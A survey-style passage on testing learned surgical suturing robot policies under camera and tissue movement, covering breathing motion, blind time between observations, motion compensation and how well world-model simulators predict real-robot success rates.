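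In an earlier study, *World Models for General Surgical Grasping* (2024), a physical robot picked up a 40 mm needle in 15 of 20 trials with random camera positions. The trials tested only grasping, and the needle was about twice as long as the one in the AMBF scene.

Software can also create new views from existing recordings. *View-Invariant Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Novel View Synthesis* uses a network that takes one image and generates the same scene from another position. The policy then learns from the generated images paired with the original movements. This would suit surgery, where demonstrations are expensive, but the network has to fill in whatever the first camera couldn't see. If the gripper hid the needle tip, the generated view might show the tip in the wrong place, and the policy could learn a wrong movement.

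### Giving the policy the camera's position or a sense of depth

Other researchers let the policy keep its ordinary images but tell it where the camera is. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, describe each pixel by the line of sight that passes through it. They use Plücker coordinates, which consist of the direction *d* of the line and a second set of three numbers

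*m* = *o* × *d*

where *o* is the position of the camera and × the cross product. Suppose the camera is 100 mm above the origin and looks straight down. For the central pixel, *d* is (0, 0, −1) and *m* is (0, 0, 0). If the camera slides 10 mm along the first axis, *m* becomes (0, 10, 0). The image may look almost the same, but the shift now appears directly in the policy's input.

This information considerably improved how ACT, diffusion policies and a third type of policy performed from new viewpoints in general robot tasks. Jiang and colleagues tested with both fixed and random backgrounds, because a policy can sometimes infer the camera's position from a familiar background. A simulated suturing scene may allow the same shortcut if its pad and surroundings always look the same. The method also needs an accurate camera position, so poor calibration on a surgical robot would cause the same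 difficulty as it does with point clouds.

Network design also matters. In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found that policies handle new viewpoints better if they keep separate information about many small areas of the image, and if the part of the network that chooses the movement also helps work out the geometry. A policy with both features transferred from simulation to a physical robot, with random camera positions and no further training. The tasks were not surgical.

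Some surgical policies learn depth from the endoscope itself. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) uses artificial surgical scenes to improve a network that reconstructs three-dimensional surfaces from stereo images. The original network had failed to reconstruct the instrument and the surface of an organ. The resulting policy doesn't need wrist cameras. (Whether a wrist or a side camera works better when both stay fixed, as in the suture-following tests of *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), is a separate question.)

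Han and colleagues trained a network on stereo video from 1,149 operations to predict where points in the scene were and how they would move over the next 1.7 seconds. They used this network as the starting point for an ACT policy, which raised the success rate for picking up a needle with a physical robot from 54% to 90% in 50 trials. The policy also represented the needle's depth more accurately than policies initialized in other ways.

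They also found that networks first trained on recorded arm positions placed nearly three times as much attention on the robot's state as other networks did. The performance of such a policy might drop more when the camera moves, because it relies more on the relation between the arm and the image. Learning from surgical video could reduce this dependence. Han and colleagues trained their network on video from many viewpoints, but they used only clips in which the endoscope stayed still to within 0.5 mm and 0.5 degrees, so all the motion came from tissue and instruments.

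## Tests that move the tissue

When the tissue moves instead of the camera, the actual distance between needle and wound changes, so the robot has to move differently. Tissue moves throughout an operation because the patient breathes, the heart beats, and instruments push and pull on organs.

### How far and how fast tissue moves

If the tissue shifts before the needle enters it, the robot only has to aim at a new place. Once the needle is inside, the same shift makes the needle and the tissue pull on each other. Breathing and heartbeat are continuous, so they affect both the approach and the insertion.

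*Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes the keyhole version of STAR, the planning-based suturing robot. The team moved a phantom bowel 14 times a minute with an amplitude of 3 mm to imitate the breathing of live animals.

Movements in the eye are far smaller. *Deep Learning-Enhanced Robotic Subretinal Injection with Real-Time Retinal Motion Compensation* (Wu, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements of 0.1 to 0.3 mm between the two extremes of a breath, and an amplitude of about 0.08 mm at roughly one cycle per second for heartbeat and breathing together. Patients under anaesthesia take 6.4 to 19.5 breaths a minute.

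Speed matters as well as distance. Tissue that swings smoothly by *A* to either side of a centre, *f* times per second, reaches a top speed of

*v* = 2π*fA*

as it passes the centre.

| Movement | Amplitude | Rate | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel phantom, imitated breathing | 3 mm | 14 per minute | 4.4 mm/s |
| Retina, largest breathing movement tested | 0.15 mm | 10 per minute | 0.16 mm/s |
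| Retina, heartbeat and breathing | 0.08 mm | about 60 per minute | 0.5 mm/s |

The combined movement of the retina covers about half the distance of the largest breathing movement, but at three times the speed. The speed given for the bowel is probably too low, because real breathing includes a pause, so the tissue has to cover the same distance in less time.

Engineers can also treat these movements as unpredictable. *CADeT* (2026) describes a controller that pulls on one organ, such as the stomach, to shape a deeper one, such as the pancreas. Its equations include breathing and heartbeat as random disturbances of limited size. This is cautious, but it doesn't take advantage of breathing being fairly regular.

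### The phantom moved before insertion

Empleo and colleagues ran nine simulated insertions in which the pad stayed still at first and then moved from time to time. The policy often steered to the new position without setting off the alarm, although the pad never moved during a demonstration. The demonstrations did include pads in many places, so once the pad came to rest, the scene looked like the start of another demonstration and the four policies produced similar actions.

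The alarm did go off when the pad moved more abruptly or further from its training positions. Empleo and colleagues attribute this to the way the pad moves in the simulator. The policy's last four observations may also contribute, because just after a jump they mix old and new positions, which never happened in training. An alarm caused by this mixture should stop within about four observations, while one caused by an unfamiliar position should last as long as the pad stays there. Curves for individual runs could show which cause was responsible, but the detector received only the maximum over all nine runs.

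The needle may still have missed the entry point even if the alarm didn't go off, and Empleo and colleagues report neither a success rate nor how far the pad moved.

In *Nail It!*, Muratore and colleagues varied the needle's position by up to 5 mm and the target's by up to 15 mm, and the average error was still only about 3 mm. But these positions apparently changed between runs rather than during them. Although single tasks lasted only 1.7 to 2.5 seconds, breathing at 15 breaths a minute can move tissue from one extreme to the other in two seconds. A policy that can handle a target in 100 different places may therefore miss one that is moving. The test also does not show how the policy would handle movement during piercing, because a script drove the needle along its insertion arc.

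### The phantom moved with the needle inside

In another 27 runs, Empleo and colleagues moved the pad after the needle had entered it. Uncertainty rose sharply towards the end of the run, and the detector reported an unfamiliar situation at about timestep 70. They don't say at which timestep they moved the pad, so the delay before detection is unknown.

The two tests are hard to compare because they used different numbers of runs. At a given timestep, a 5% chance of a false alarm per run, as in the dropped-needle example, becomes 37% for the maximum of nine runs and 75% for the maximum of 27. Part of the difference between the tests could therefore come from the number of runs, unless the calibration allowed for it. The sharp rise after the pad moved is better evidence that the policies disagreed.

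Empleo and colleagues explain that moving the pad around an inserted needle pushes the robot's arm into positions that training never covered.

### From a distance to a force

Before contact, an error of 5 mm is only a distance. The robot can correct it in the next movement, and the patient comes to no harm in the meantime. After insertion, the gripper holds one end of the needle and the tissue surrounds the other. If the tissue moves and the gripper doesn't, something has to stretch or bend. For small movements, the force is roughly

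*F* = *k*δ

where δ is the distance that the tissue has moved relative to the gripper and *k* is the combined stiffness of tissue, needle and instrument. With a stiffness of 0.1 N/mm, a value chosen only for illustration, a shift of 5 mm produces 0.5 N. If the policy then moves the gripper 2 mm in the wrong direction, the force rises to 0.7 N.

The formula stops working when the tissue tears. The force then drops, so a low reading at the end of a run could mean either a gentle stitch or a torn wound. A test would need to record the highest force during the run as well as the damage at the end.

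Tissue movement also changes the correct response, because the needle has to turn about the centre of its own arc, and that centre moves with the tissue. If the pad slides 5 mm to the left, the gripper should move 5 mm to the left before it continues turning. If it keeps turning about the old centre, it drags the needle's shaft sideways through the hole.

As in the moved-camera test, Empleo and colleagues call the policy's behaviour corrective but give no success rate. They also don't report the force on the tissue. From the published description, the policy could have either followed the pad and finished the arc cleanly or forced the needle through.

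A simulator can record such forces. *Contact-Stable Deformable Tissue Simulation Using Implicit Integration and Live-Pose Grasp Constraints* (2026) describes one for testing surgical policies before animal trials. It turns depth recordings of a surgical field into soft simulated organs and measures contact force, how far the tissue lifts, and how well the instruments follow their commands. The accuracy of its force readings would depend on how accurately it models tissue stiffness, but the readings would still distinguish a gentle correction from a violent one.

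### Continuing, stopping or following

Empleo and colleagues note that detecting unfamiliar situations can conflict with letting a policy generalise. Continuing after an alarm does little harm if the needle is in the air and the target is still visible to the policy. Once the needle is in the tissue, nobody can say that continuing is safe without measuring force or damage.

Stopping is also dangerous, because the robot then holds the needle rigidly while the patient keeps breathing. If the tissue swings 5 mm to either side of centre, it can move up to 10 mm relative to the needle before the surgeon takes over. The barrier can't prevent this either, since its safe region stays in one place.

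Until the surgeon takes control, it might be safer for the robot to follow the tissue without driving the needle deeper, or to let its arm give way under load. Either response requires the robot to measure the tissue's movement or the force on the instrument. The Danish policy measures neither directly, so it would need extra equipment or software.

### How far tissue moves between two looks

How far tissue can move unnoticed depends on how long the robot takes to carry out each chunk. Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, ran policies on a physical dVRK that executed 20 movements before taking in a new image. They had trained one policy on data at 30 movements per second and others at 15. If the robot carries out the movements at the same rates, the policies are blind for

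20/30 = 0.67 s  or  20/15 = 1.33 s.

Suppose the tissue swings 5 mm to either side of centre at 0.25 Hz, or 15 breaths a minute. The furthest it can move in a time τ, up to half a breath, is

Δ = 2*A* sin(π*f*τ)

For 0.67 s this gives 10 × sin 30° = 5.0 mm, and for 1.33 s it gives 10 × sin 60° = 8.7 mm. The next table shows the same calculation for shorter chunks and for the smaller movement used with STAR.

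| Movements per look | Blind time | Tissue at 5 mm, 15 breaths a minute | Tissue at 3 mm, 14 breaths a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 at 30 per second | 0.13 s | 1.0 mm | 0.6 mm |
| 4 at 15 per second | 0.27 s | 2.1 mm | 1.2 mm |
| 20 at 30 per second | 0.67 s | 5.0 mm | 2.8 mm |
| 20 at 15 per second | 1.33 s | 8.7 mm | 5.0 mm |

STAR aimed for stitches 3 mm apart, so even the smaller tissue movement could put a needle almost a whole stitch out of place. The Danish policy executes four movements at a time, but the length of its timestep is unknown, so the first two rows are only a guide to how it would perform.

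These are worst cases, in which the tissue passes through the centre of its motion halfway through the blind period. If the tissue instead reaches its turning point then, it strays by only 0.7 mm in 0.67 s. The same policy could therefore place one stitch well and the next badly, depending on when in the breathing cycle it last received an image.

Zbinden and colleagues chose 20 movements by trial to balance responsiveness and stability. They did this with the suture pad in a consistent place, where a long blind period does little harm. The best number would probably be lower on moving tissue.

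### Shorter chunks

Having the policy observe the scene more often is the obvious remedy, but one study suggests this can be taken too far. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion policy to remove a rabbit's appendix. The policy predicts 16 movements and executes three before predicting again. In a simulator with soft organs, they compared this setting with executing one movement per prediction, using 16 runs for each.

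| Movements executed per prediction | Runs in which the instrument strained its port | Runs that completed the approach safely |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 81% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% |

A run counted as a failure if the instrument's shaft moved more than 10 mm from the port where it enters the body. This typically happened when the policy pushed hard on tissue or drove the instrument into the phantom.

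More frequent observations may have hurt performance because a diffusion policy samples at random each time, so successive movements may come from different plans. The arm's slow response may also have contributed, since each new observation came before the last movement had taken full effect. Sixteen runs per setting is a small sample, and the test did not measure how well the policy followed moving tissue. Still, a policy needs retesting after its chunks are shortened.

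Shorter chunks also can't remove the delay in the robot arms. Yee and colleagues measured a pure delay of 85 ms in theirs, followed by a gradual response with a time constant of 205 ms. Their policy took about another 24 ms to compute a prediction. These add up to about 0.31 s, during which the tissue in the example can move 2.5 mm at its top speed of 7.9 mm/s. Their system partly compensates by skipping the first movements of each chunk, which are out of date by the time the arm can execute them.

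### Tracking the tissue and predicting its movement

Another approach is to leave the policy as it is and let a separate program follow the tissue. The program measures how far the tissue has moved and adds that distance to the policy's command:

*p*<sub>robot</sub> = *p*<sub>policy</sub> + *d*

where *p*<sub>policy</sub> is the position that the policy requests and *d* the tissue's displacement since the policy's last image. It is important to start counting from that image. If *d* included earlier movement as well, the policy would already have corrected for it, and the robot would overshoot.

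*Respiratory Motion Compensation and Haptic Feedback for X-ray-Guided Teleoperated Robotic Needle Insertion* (2025) describes a system that divides the work in this way, but with a person in place of the policy. The robot keeps the needle aligned with a moving target while the person pushes it in by remote control. In the test, the target was a 3 mm lead ball inside a silicone liver, which a cart moved in two directions. During training, X-ray images showed where the ball was while an electromagnetic sensor recorded the breathing. The program learned how the two were related and could then estimate the ball's position from the sensor alone.

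Any measurement is slightly old by the time the robot acts on it, so some systems predict the movement. Wu, Esfandiari and colleagues did this for an injection beneath the retina. They mounted pig eyes on a stage that moved up and down, and a neural network used the last 20 measured depths of the retina's surface to predict the next one, a quarter of a second ahead. The robot then adjusted the needle's speed:

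*v* = min(*k*|*d*<sub>target</sub> − *d*<sub>current</sub>|, *v*<sub>max</sub>)

The needle moves faster the further it is from its intended depth, up to a limit. The system uses learning to read the images and predict the motion, but an ordinary formula controls the needle.

The researchers compared the network with a simpler method that fits a sine wave to the same 20 measurements. For the largest and fastest movement, the root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, was 34 µm for the network and 135 µm for the sine wave. But the sine wave was a weak baseline. Always predicting the centre of the movement would have given a smaller error, about 106 µm. Twenty measurements at four per second cover five seconds, which is less than one breath at the rates tested, so the sine-wave method was unlikely to find the right frequency.

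A fairer comparison might be to assume that the retina stays still for the next quarter of a second. For a perfect sine wave of the same size and speed, that gives an error of about 28 µm, slightly less than the network's. Image noise would increase this error in real measurements, so the network may still be better. The published comparison doesn't show how much prediction helps over such a short time.

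The needle tests show how much harder the task becomes after contact.

| Test | Amplitude of the movement | Root-mean-square error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, above the retina | 100 µm | 12.6 µm | 23.0 µm |
| Simulation, inside the retina | 100 µm | 9.0 µm | 22.3 µm |
| Pig eye, above the retina | 50 µm | 16.4 µm | 43.5 µm |
| Pig eye, inside the retina | 50 µm | 36.3 µm | 200.0 µm |

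In simulation, the error was slightly smaller inside the tissue than above it. In the pig eyes, it was more than twice as large inside the tissue as above it, and the largest error was twice the full range of the stage's movement. Wu, Esfandiari and colleagues name two difficulties inside a real eye: the needle deforms the retina, and it blocks part of the image that the robot uses to find the retina. A suture needle also deforms the tissue around it and blocks part of the image, so tracking gets worse once the needle is inside the tissue, when errors begin to put force on it.

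A policy could also learn to anticipate movement. Han and colleagues' network predicts movement 1.7 seconds ahead, longer than either blind period in the example, but its value for sewing moving tissue is unknown.

### Waiting for a pause in breathing

STAR avoids most of the prediction problem by planning and placing its stitches only when the tissue is at rest. At 14 breaths a minute, each breath lasts 4.3 seconds and includes a short pause. Markers on the bowel show up in near-infrared light, and a neural network uses their last two seconds of movement to classify the tissue as moving or still.

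Saeidi and colleagues tested this network on 165 breathing cycles of a phantom, at three distances and in 11 orientations. It correctly identified the start and end of the movement in 91.5% of cycles, compared with 75.8% and 48.5% for two conventional methods. On 60 samples from operations on pigs, it scored 90%. If each stitch depends on one breath, an error rate of 8.5% means about two misjudged breaths for a bowel that needs 24 stitches. Some of those errors would be harmless, such as when the robot misses a pause and waits for the next one.

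Waiting doesn't help when the tissue comes to rest somewhere else, so STAR takes a new image after each stitch and asks the operator to approve a new plan if the tissue has shifted by more than 3 mm. The researchers tested this by loosening and tightening the threads that held the phantom bowel in place. The threshold is fairly high, because a shift just below it is almost as large as the planned distance between stitches. The new plans and the operator's supervision added nearly 20 minutes per bowel.

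The method suits STAR's motorised suturing tool. A learned policy that drives an ordinary curved needle might need longer than one pause, and the tissue would start moving again with the needle halfway through. The anaesthetist can lengthen the pause by briefly holding the patient's breath, and the liver phantom experiments included breath-holds at different phases. Otherwise the robot has to follow the tissue during the insertion, even if it started during a pause.

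### Learned policies on living tissue

Some learned systems have operated on tissue that moves with real breathing, but no policy in the following tests pushed a suture needle through it. Yee and colleagues tested their appendix policy on four live rabbits. It finished the operation in three of them, with a surgeon telling it which phase came next. In the fourth, the arm's controller stopped at the hand-over, before the policy had moved anything. The policy controlled the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds at a time, almost certainly long enough for several breaths.

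The results don't include how far the appendix moved, so they don't show how much movement the policy can handle. One instrument probably steadied the appendix by holding and lifting it while the other cut. A suturing robot could similarly grip the edge of the wound with its free instrument, but it would have to let go to catch the needle on the other side.

Yee and colleagues trained this policy on 849 demonstrations from live rabbits and conclude that a policy for live tissue needs live demonstrations. They base this on the finding that training first on dead rabbits clearly reduced prediction errors only when they used a quarter of the live data. This shows that the dead-tissue data added little, but not how a policy trained on dead tissue alone would perform in a breathing animal.

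In *Long-Short Term Agents for Pure-Vision Bronchoscopy Robotic Autonomy* (2026), a vision-based system steered a flexible endoscope through the airways of a live pig. Breathing deformed the airways and added reflections to the images, but the system reached all its targets. Unlike a needle in tissue, however, an endoscope can touch the airway wall and slide along it.

The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025) reports a live-animal trial at the university in which a robot performed several tasks from camera images alone. According to Yee and colleagues, the robot used policies trained in simulation to pull tissue aside, pick up gauze and place clips. A policy can thus transfer from a simulator to a breathing animal for tasks where an error of a few millimetres matters less than it does in suturing.

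Tests closer to suturing have mostly left out tissue movement. *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots* included moving targets, but the robot only had to grasp them. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* compared policies that pull the thread through after each stitch. Its 32 test configurations varied the amount of training data, the camera's viewpoint and the background. In a live trial, a surgeon drove the needle and completed 92% of stitches with help from the best policy.

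## How well simulated results predict results on a real robot

A simulated test with a moved camera or a sliding pad is useful only if the policy would behave similarly on a physical robot. Roboticists call the difference in behaviour the sim-to-real gap, and they measure it by running the same policies in simulation and on a robot. Empleo and colleagues describe only simulator tests of the Danish policy, so the size of its gap is unknown. The main comparisons of simulated and real suturing come from two simulators that NVIDIA developed with partners. Both are world models, which generate video instead of solving equations of motion.

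### What a simulator has to get right

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* that a simulator should rank policies in the same order as physical trials do, but need not copy real behaviour exactly. They want researchers to be able to tell from the simulated results whether a change improves a policy. The ranking is also enough to decide which of several policies to test on the robot.

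If a developer's safety argument relies on a policy completing 95% of stitches in simulation, the success rate on the real robot has to be close to that. The policy also has to fail in the same ways on the robot as in simulation, because a dropped needle calls for a different safeguard from a missed entry point.

A simulator can match a policy's success rate on the real robot without predicting which trials will fail. For example, a policy could succeed in five of ten physical trials and in five of ten simulated trials that start from the same positions, but the simulated successes could be the five trials that failed on the robot.

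### Three measures and a worked example

Let *R*<sub>i</sub> be the real success rate of policy *i* and *S*<sub>i</sub> its simulated success rate. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs follow a rising straight line:

*r* = Σ(*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R̄*)(*S*<sub>i</sub> − *S̄*) / √(Σ(*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R̄*)² · Σ(*S*<sub>i</sub> − *S̄*)²)

where *R̄* and *S̄* are the averages. It is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect falling line.

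Mean maximum rank violation, which Li and colleagues introduced, measures mistakes in ranking. If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the size of the mistake is the difference between their real success rates. The measure takes the worst mistake involving each policy and averages over all *N* policies:

MMRV = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> *V*<sub>ij</sub>

where *V*<sub>ij</sub> is |*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R*<sub>j</sub>| if the order is wrong and zero if it is right. Swapping two policies that are almost equally good therefore costs little.

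Mean bias is the average of *S*<sub>i</sub> − *R*<sub>i</sub>. A positive value means that the simulator is too optimistic.

Take three policies:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Difference | Worst ranking mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.2 |

The simulator ranks C above B, although B's real success rate is 0.3 higher. This gives a rank violation of (0 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2. The correlation is 0.76, which many people would call strong. The bias is only 0.1 because the errors for A and B cancel out, but C's simulated success rate is two and a half times its real one.

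A simulator that halved every success rate would still have a correlation of 1 and no rank violation, but its bias would be −0.25 if the real success rates averaged 50%. Li and colleagues also point out that random variation can change the correlation drastically when the policies have similar real success rates. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) gives the same warning and reports several measures together.

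### A suturing test generated as video

The first of the two simulators, Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, started as a general video model with two billion parameters. Zbinden and colleagues trained it further on 3,036 episodes of suture-pad work, about 13 hours of video from a single dVRK. The episodes include successes, recoveries and failures. The network was not given the geometry of the arms or the stiffness of the pad, so it had to learn how the arms and pad behave from the recordings.

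A simulated trial runs as follows:

1. The program takes the first endoscope image from a physical trial.
2. The policy receives this image and outputs a chunk of movements.
3. The program converts the movements to ten per second and passes the first 12 to the world model, which generates 12 images, or 1.2 seconds of video.
4. The policy receives the last of these images, and the loop repeats until the trial reaches its step limit.
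5. A separate network classifies the finished video as a success or a failure.

The classifier uses V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on video, and was trained on 2,310 short clips labelled by people. It checks for task completion and for physical anomalies, such as a gripper passing through an object. If an anomaly comes before completion, the trial counts as a failure, so that a stitch that depended on an impossible event is not scored as a success.

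The classifier agreed with the human labels about as well as the two human raters agreed with each other (0.836 versus 0.811, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Zbinden and colleagues tested three general-purpose robot policies (π0, GR00T N1 and GR00T N1.5), each halfway through training and fully trained. Each of these six versions attempted each of four tasks ten times, for a total of 240 physical trials. The world model simulated each trial three times with different random numbers.

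### Agreement by task

The next table compares real success rates with simulated ones, first with human raters judging the generated videos and then with the classifier.

| Task | Correlation, human raters | Rank violation, human raters | Correlation, classifier | Rank violation, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle pickup | 0.806 | 0.067 | 0.639 | 0.100 |
| Hand-over | 0.468 | 0.217 | 0.656 | 0.133 |
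| Needle throw | 0.716 | 0.183 | 0.639 | 0.117 |
| Knot tying | 0.840 | 0.050 | 0.729 | 0.033 |
| Average | 0.707 | 0.129 | 0.666 | 0.096 |

Zbinden and colleagues also calculated the correlation across all 24 combinations of checkpoint and task, which was 0.718 with human raters and 0.756 with the classifier. These pooled figures partly reflect differences between the tasks, so a simulator that reproduced only which tasks are hard could score well without helping anyone choose between two policies for the same task.

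The correlations for single tasks are more direct evidence on that question, but each is calculated from only six points. At that sample size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to differ from zero at the usual 5% level, and only the one for knot tying with human raters does. Choosing between two nearly finished versions of a policy is also harder than this comparison, which the half-trained checkpoints probably made easier by widening the range of success rates.

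The simulator overestimated success rates, with a bias of 0.140 with human raters and 0.153 with the classifier. A policy that succeeds half the time on the robot would typically appear to succeed about 65% of the time in the simulator. The time limits may explain part of this gap. Policies had one minute per task on the robot. In the simulator, they had 1,000 steps for the needle throw and 750 for the other tasks, which is 100 and 75 seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second.

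The policies also received images at different intervals in the two settings. At its training rate, π0 would receive a new image every 0.67 seconds on the robot and every 1.2 seconds in the simulator.

Precise tasks tend to be hard to simulate. In *X2Real* (2026), a physics-based benchmark for general robot tasks, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96 for ordinary tasks but fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. One policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials but never in simulation. Suturing is closer to the precision tasks, although a world model may make different kinds of errors from a physics-based simulator.

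Zbinden and colleagues also tested three gallbladder-removal tasks in nine trials on pig tissue. The policy succeeded in seven real trials and eight simulated ones. A simulator that always predicted success would have been wrong in only two trials, so nine trials are too few to distinguish a good simulator from one that overestimates success.

### Why failed attempts belong in the training data

The first versions of Cosmos-Surg-dVRK learned only from successful episodes. In such data, a gripper that closes near a needle always ends up holding it, so a network trained on it is unlikely to generate a miss. Zbinden and colleagues also recorded failed episodes and compared models trained with and without them.

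| | Trained with failures | Trained without failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | 0.140 | 0.325 |
| Average correlation | 0.707 | 0.617 |
| Average rank violation | 0.129 | 0.146 |

Without failures, a policy that really succeeds 40% of the time would appear, on average, to succeed more than 70% of the time. The ranking of policies worsened much less, and for knot tying it improved slightly. A developer who looked only at rankings might therefore miss how much the simulator overestimated success rates.

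Including failures increased the amount of training data as well as its variety, but a result from another group also supports including them. *ProWorld* (2026) tested policies on non-surgical tasks and fitted a line relating real success *x* to simulated success *y*, both in per cent. The line changed from *y* = 0.76*x* + 18.41 to *y* = 0.82*x* + 10.53 when training included failures. A policy with a real success rate of 10% would then appear to succeed 19% of the time instead of 26%, so the simulator still overestimated the success of weak policies.

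### One robot setup and one place for the pad

All the physical suture-pad trials used the same robot configuration and pad position, and varied only the needle's starting position. The correlation of 0.756 therefore applies to an undisturbed scene, and nobody has shown that the simulator predicts real results when the camera or the tissue moves.

Cosmos-Surg-dVRK is also poorly suited to such tests. Its only inputs are an image and the robot's movements, so a researcher cannot command the pad to slide halfway through a trial. A researcher could start with an image from a moved camera, but the network might have been trained on few images from that view. The simulator generates the endoscope's view but no other camera views or arm positions, so it cannot test policies that need wrist cameras or joint sensors.

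Zbinden and colleagues gave the gallbladder version some hand-made movements that differed from the training data. They show example videos of the results but no comparison with a physical robot making the same movements.

Evidence from other robot tasks suggests caution. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models on small changes in an object's position, orientation or size. They chose 60 pairs of nearby conditions where a policy's success rates in an ordinary simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points, then ran the same policy in each world model.

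In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world model understated the difference. In one example, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

One of the seven was Cosmos-Predict2.5, the video model that NVIDIA's later surgical simulators build on. It predicted the right direction of change in 58% of comparisons for position, 32% for orientation and 39% for size, with a prediction of no change counting as wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not test a surgical version, but if surgical versions have the same weakness, a policy could look robust to a shifted pad only because the generated video barely reflects the shift.

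Li and colleagues compared how policies performed on two types of physical robot and in physics-based simulations of those robots, over about 1,500 trials in total. They found that the simulations reproduced the policies' sensitivity to several kinds of change in the scene. The tasks were not surgical, but a laboratory with a dVRK could run the same comparison by moving the endoscope through measured angles.

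### More data, but no test with a policy

Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) then built a much larger dataset in *Open-H-Embodiment*, combining 780 hours of medical robot recordings from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot. Nearly two thirds of it comes from operations on patients, and 57 hours show suturing and knot tying. They used part of the data to train Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator, a world model that covers nine robot platforms.

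In a replay test, the model received one image and the recorded movements from an episode left out of its training data, and 72 generated images were compared with the real ones pixel by pixel. The images matched better for bench scenes than for tissue, where reflections, changing light and hidden instruments make prediction harder.

Replay leaves out the feedback between the policy and the video. In a policy test, if a generated image shows the needle slightly out of place, the policy moves differently, that movement changes the next image, and the errors can grow. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of world models for testing robot policies, concludes that accurate replay alone does not make a model suitable for such tests.

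Pixel comparisons also give little weight to a needle or thread, because it covers only a small part of the image. *How Far Are Surgeons from Surgical World Models?* (2025) proposes judging generated surgery at four levels: the scene's appearance, the handling of instruments, the tissue's response and the surgical purpose. A pixel score mainly measures appearance. Nelson and colleagues note that their measures do not assess whether instruments are in the right place or whether contact with tissue is plausible.

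They also report that most of the recordings show successful work, although there is evidence that failures matter. The new model covers far more robots and procedures than Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, but the published tests do not show whether it predicts success rates.

Nelson and colleagues used Cosmos-Surg-dVRK to narrow down checkpoints of their own policies before trying them on a robot. This is a sensible use because the physical test still follows, so a wrong choice mainly wastes laboratory time. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a physics-based simulator proved useful in the same way. For one policy that packed a soft toy, both real and simulated success peaked after 5,000 training steps and was lower after 7,000.

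### What real-time generation gained and cost

In *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (August 2026), Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues presented a surgical world model fast enough for live use. They further trained Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator on the suture-pad data, including the failures. The resulting model needs 35 rounds of noise removal to produce a piece of video. They then used it as the teacher for a faster student model that needs only two.

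The student generates each block of video using only earlier images. It was trained partly on images it had generated itself, which prepares it for its own mistakes, much as recordings of recoveries prepare a policy.

The student model produces 12 images in 74 milliseconds on one workstation graphics processor. At ten images per second of simulated time, that is about 16 times faster than real time. A person can steer the simulated instruments with a keyboard, a virtual-reality headset or the console of a commercial surgical robot. For policy tests, the main benefit of the speed is that researchers can run more trials.

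Agreement with the physical robot was worse overall. The comparison again used half-trained and fully trained checkpoints of the same three types of policy.

| | Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, classifier | Cosmos-H-Dreams |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all tasks | 0.756 | 0.696 |
| Average rank violation | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Mean bias | 0.153 | −0.12 |
| Correlation, needle pickup | 0.639 | 0.67 |
| Correlation, needle throw | 0.639 | 0.77 |
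| Correlation, hand-over | 0.656 | −0.39 |
| Correlation, knot tying | 0.729 | −0.24 |

The two overall correlations are close, and with 24 points each, the difference could easily be due to chance. However, the rank violation more than doubled. Although the overall correlation was 0.696, the correlations for hand-over and knot tying were negative, so policies that did better on the robot tended to score lower in the simulator. With six points per task, these negative correlations could also be due to chance, but they give no support for using the simulator to choose between policies on those tasks.

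Gamazo Tejero and colleagues link the poor results to scenes where several thin structures overlap. When the thread folds or crosses itself, the student may generate the wrong shape, which the teacher does much less often. The researchers conclude that the new model cannot yet replace the slower simulator for fine two-handed work.

It is still uncertain how much accuracy is lost from the increase in speed alone. Cosmos-H-Dreams also has a newer base model and different training data, and the published comparison includes no policy results for its teacher. If the teacher ranked the policies well, the loss of accuracy would have to come from the student.

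The bias of −0.12 means that the simulator understates success on average across tasks and policies, but a particular policy may still do worse on the real robot than in simulation. The negative sign may also come from the scoring. If the classifier treats a badly drawn thread as a physical anomaly, it will count some good attempts as failures.

Underestimates can also lead a developer to reject the best policy. *PrimeSim* (2026) describes a world model for general robot tasks that underestimated the three strongest of eight policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, so the model is less useful for choosing between checkpoints.

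### Invented contact and missing force

World models can generate events that physics does not allow. Zbinden and colleagues saw needles snap into misaligned grippers and fall out of perfect grasps. The first error was more common, which fits the positive bias.

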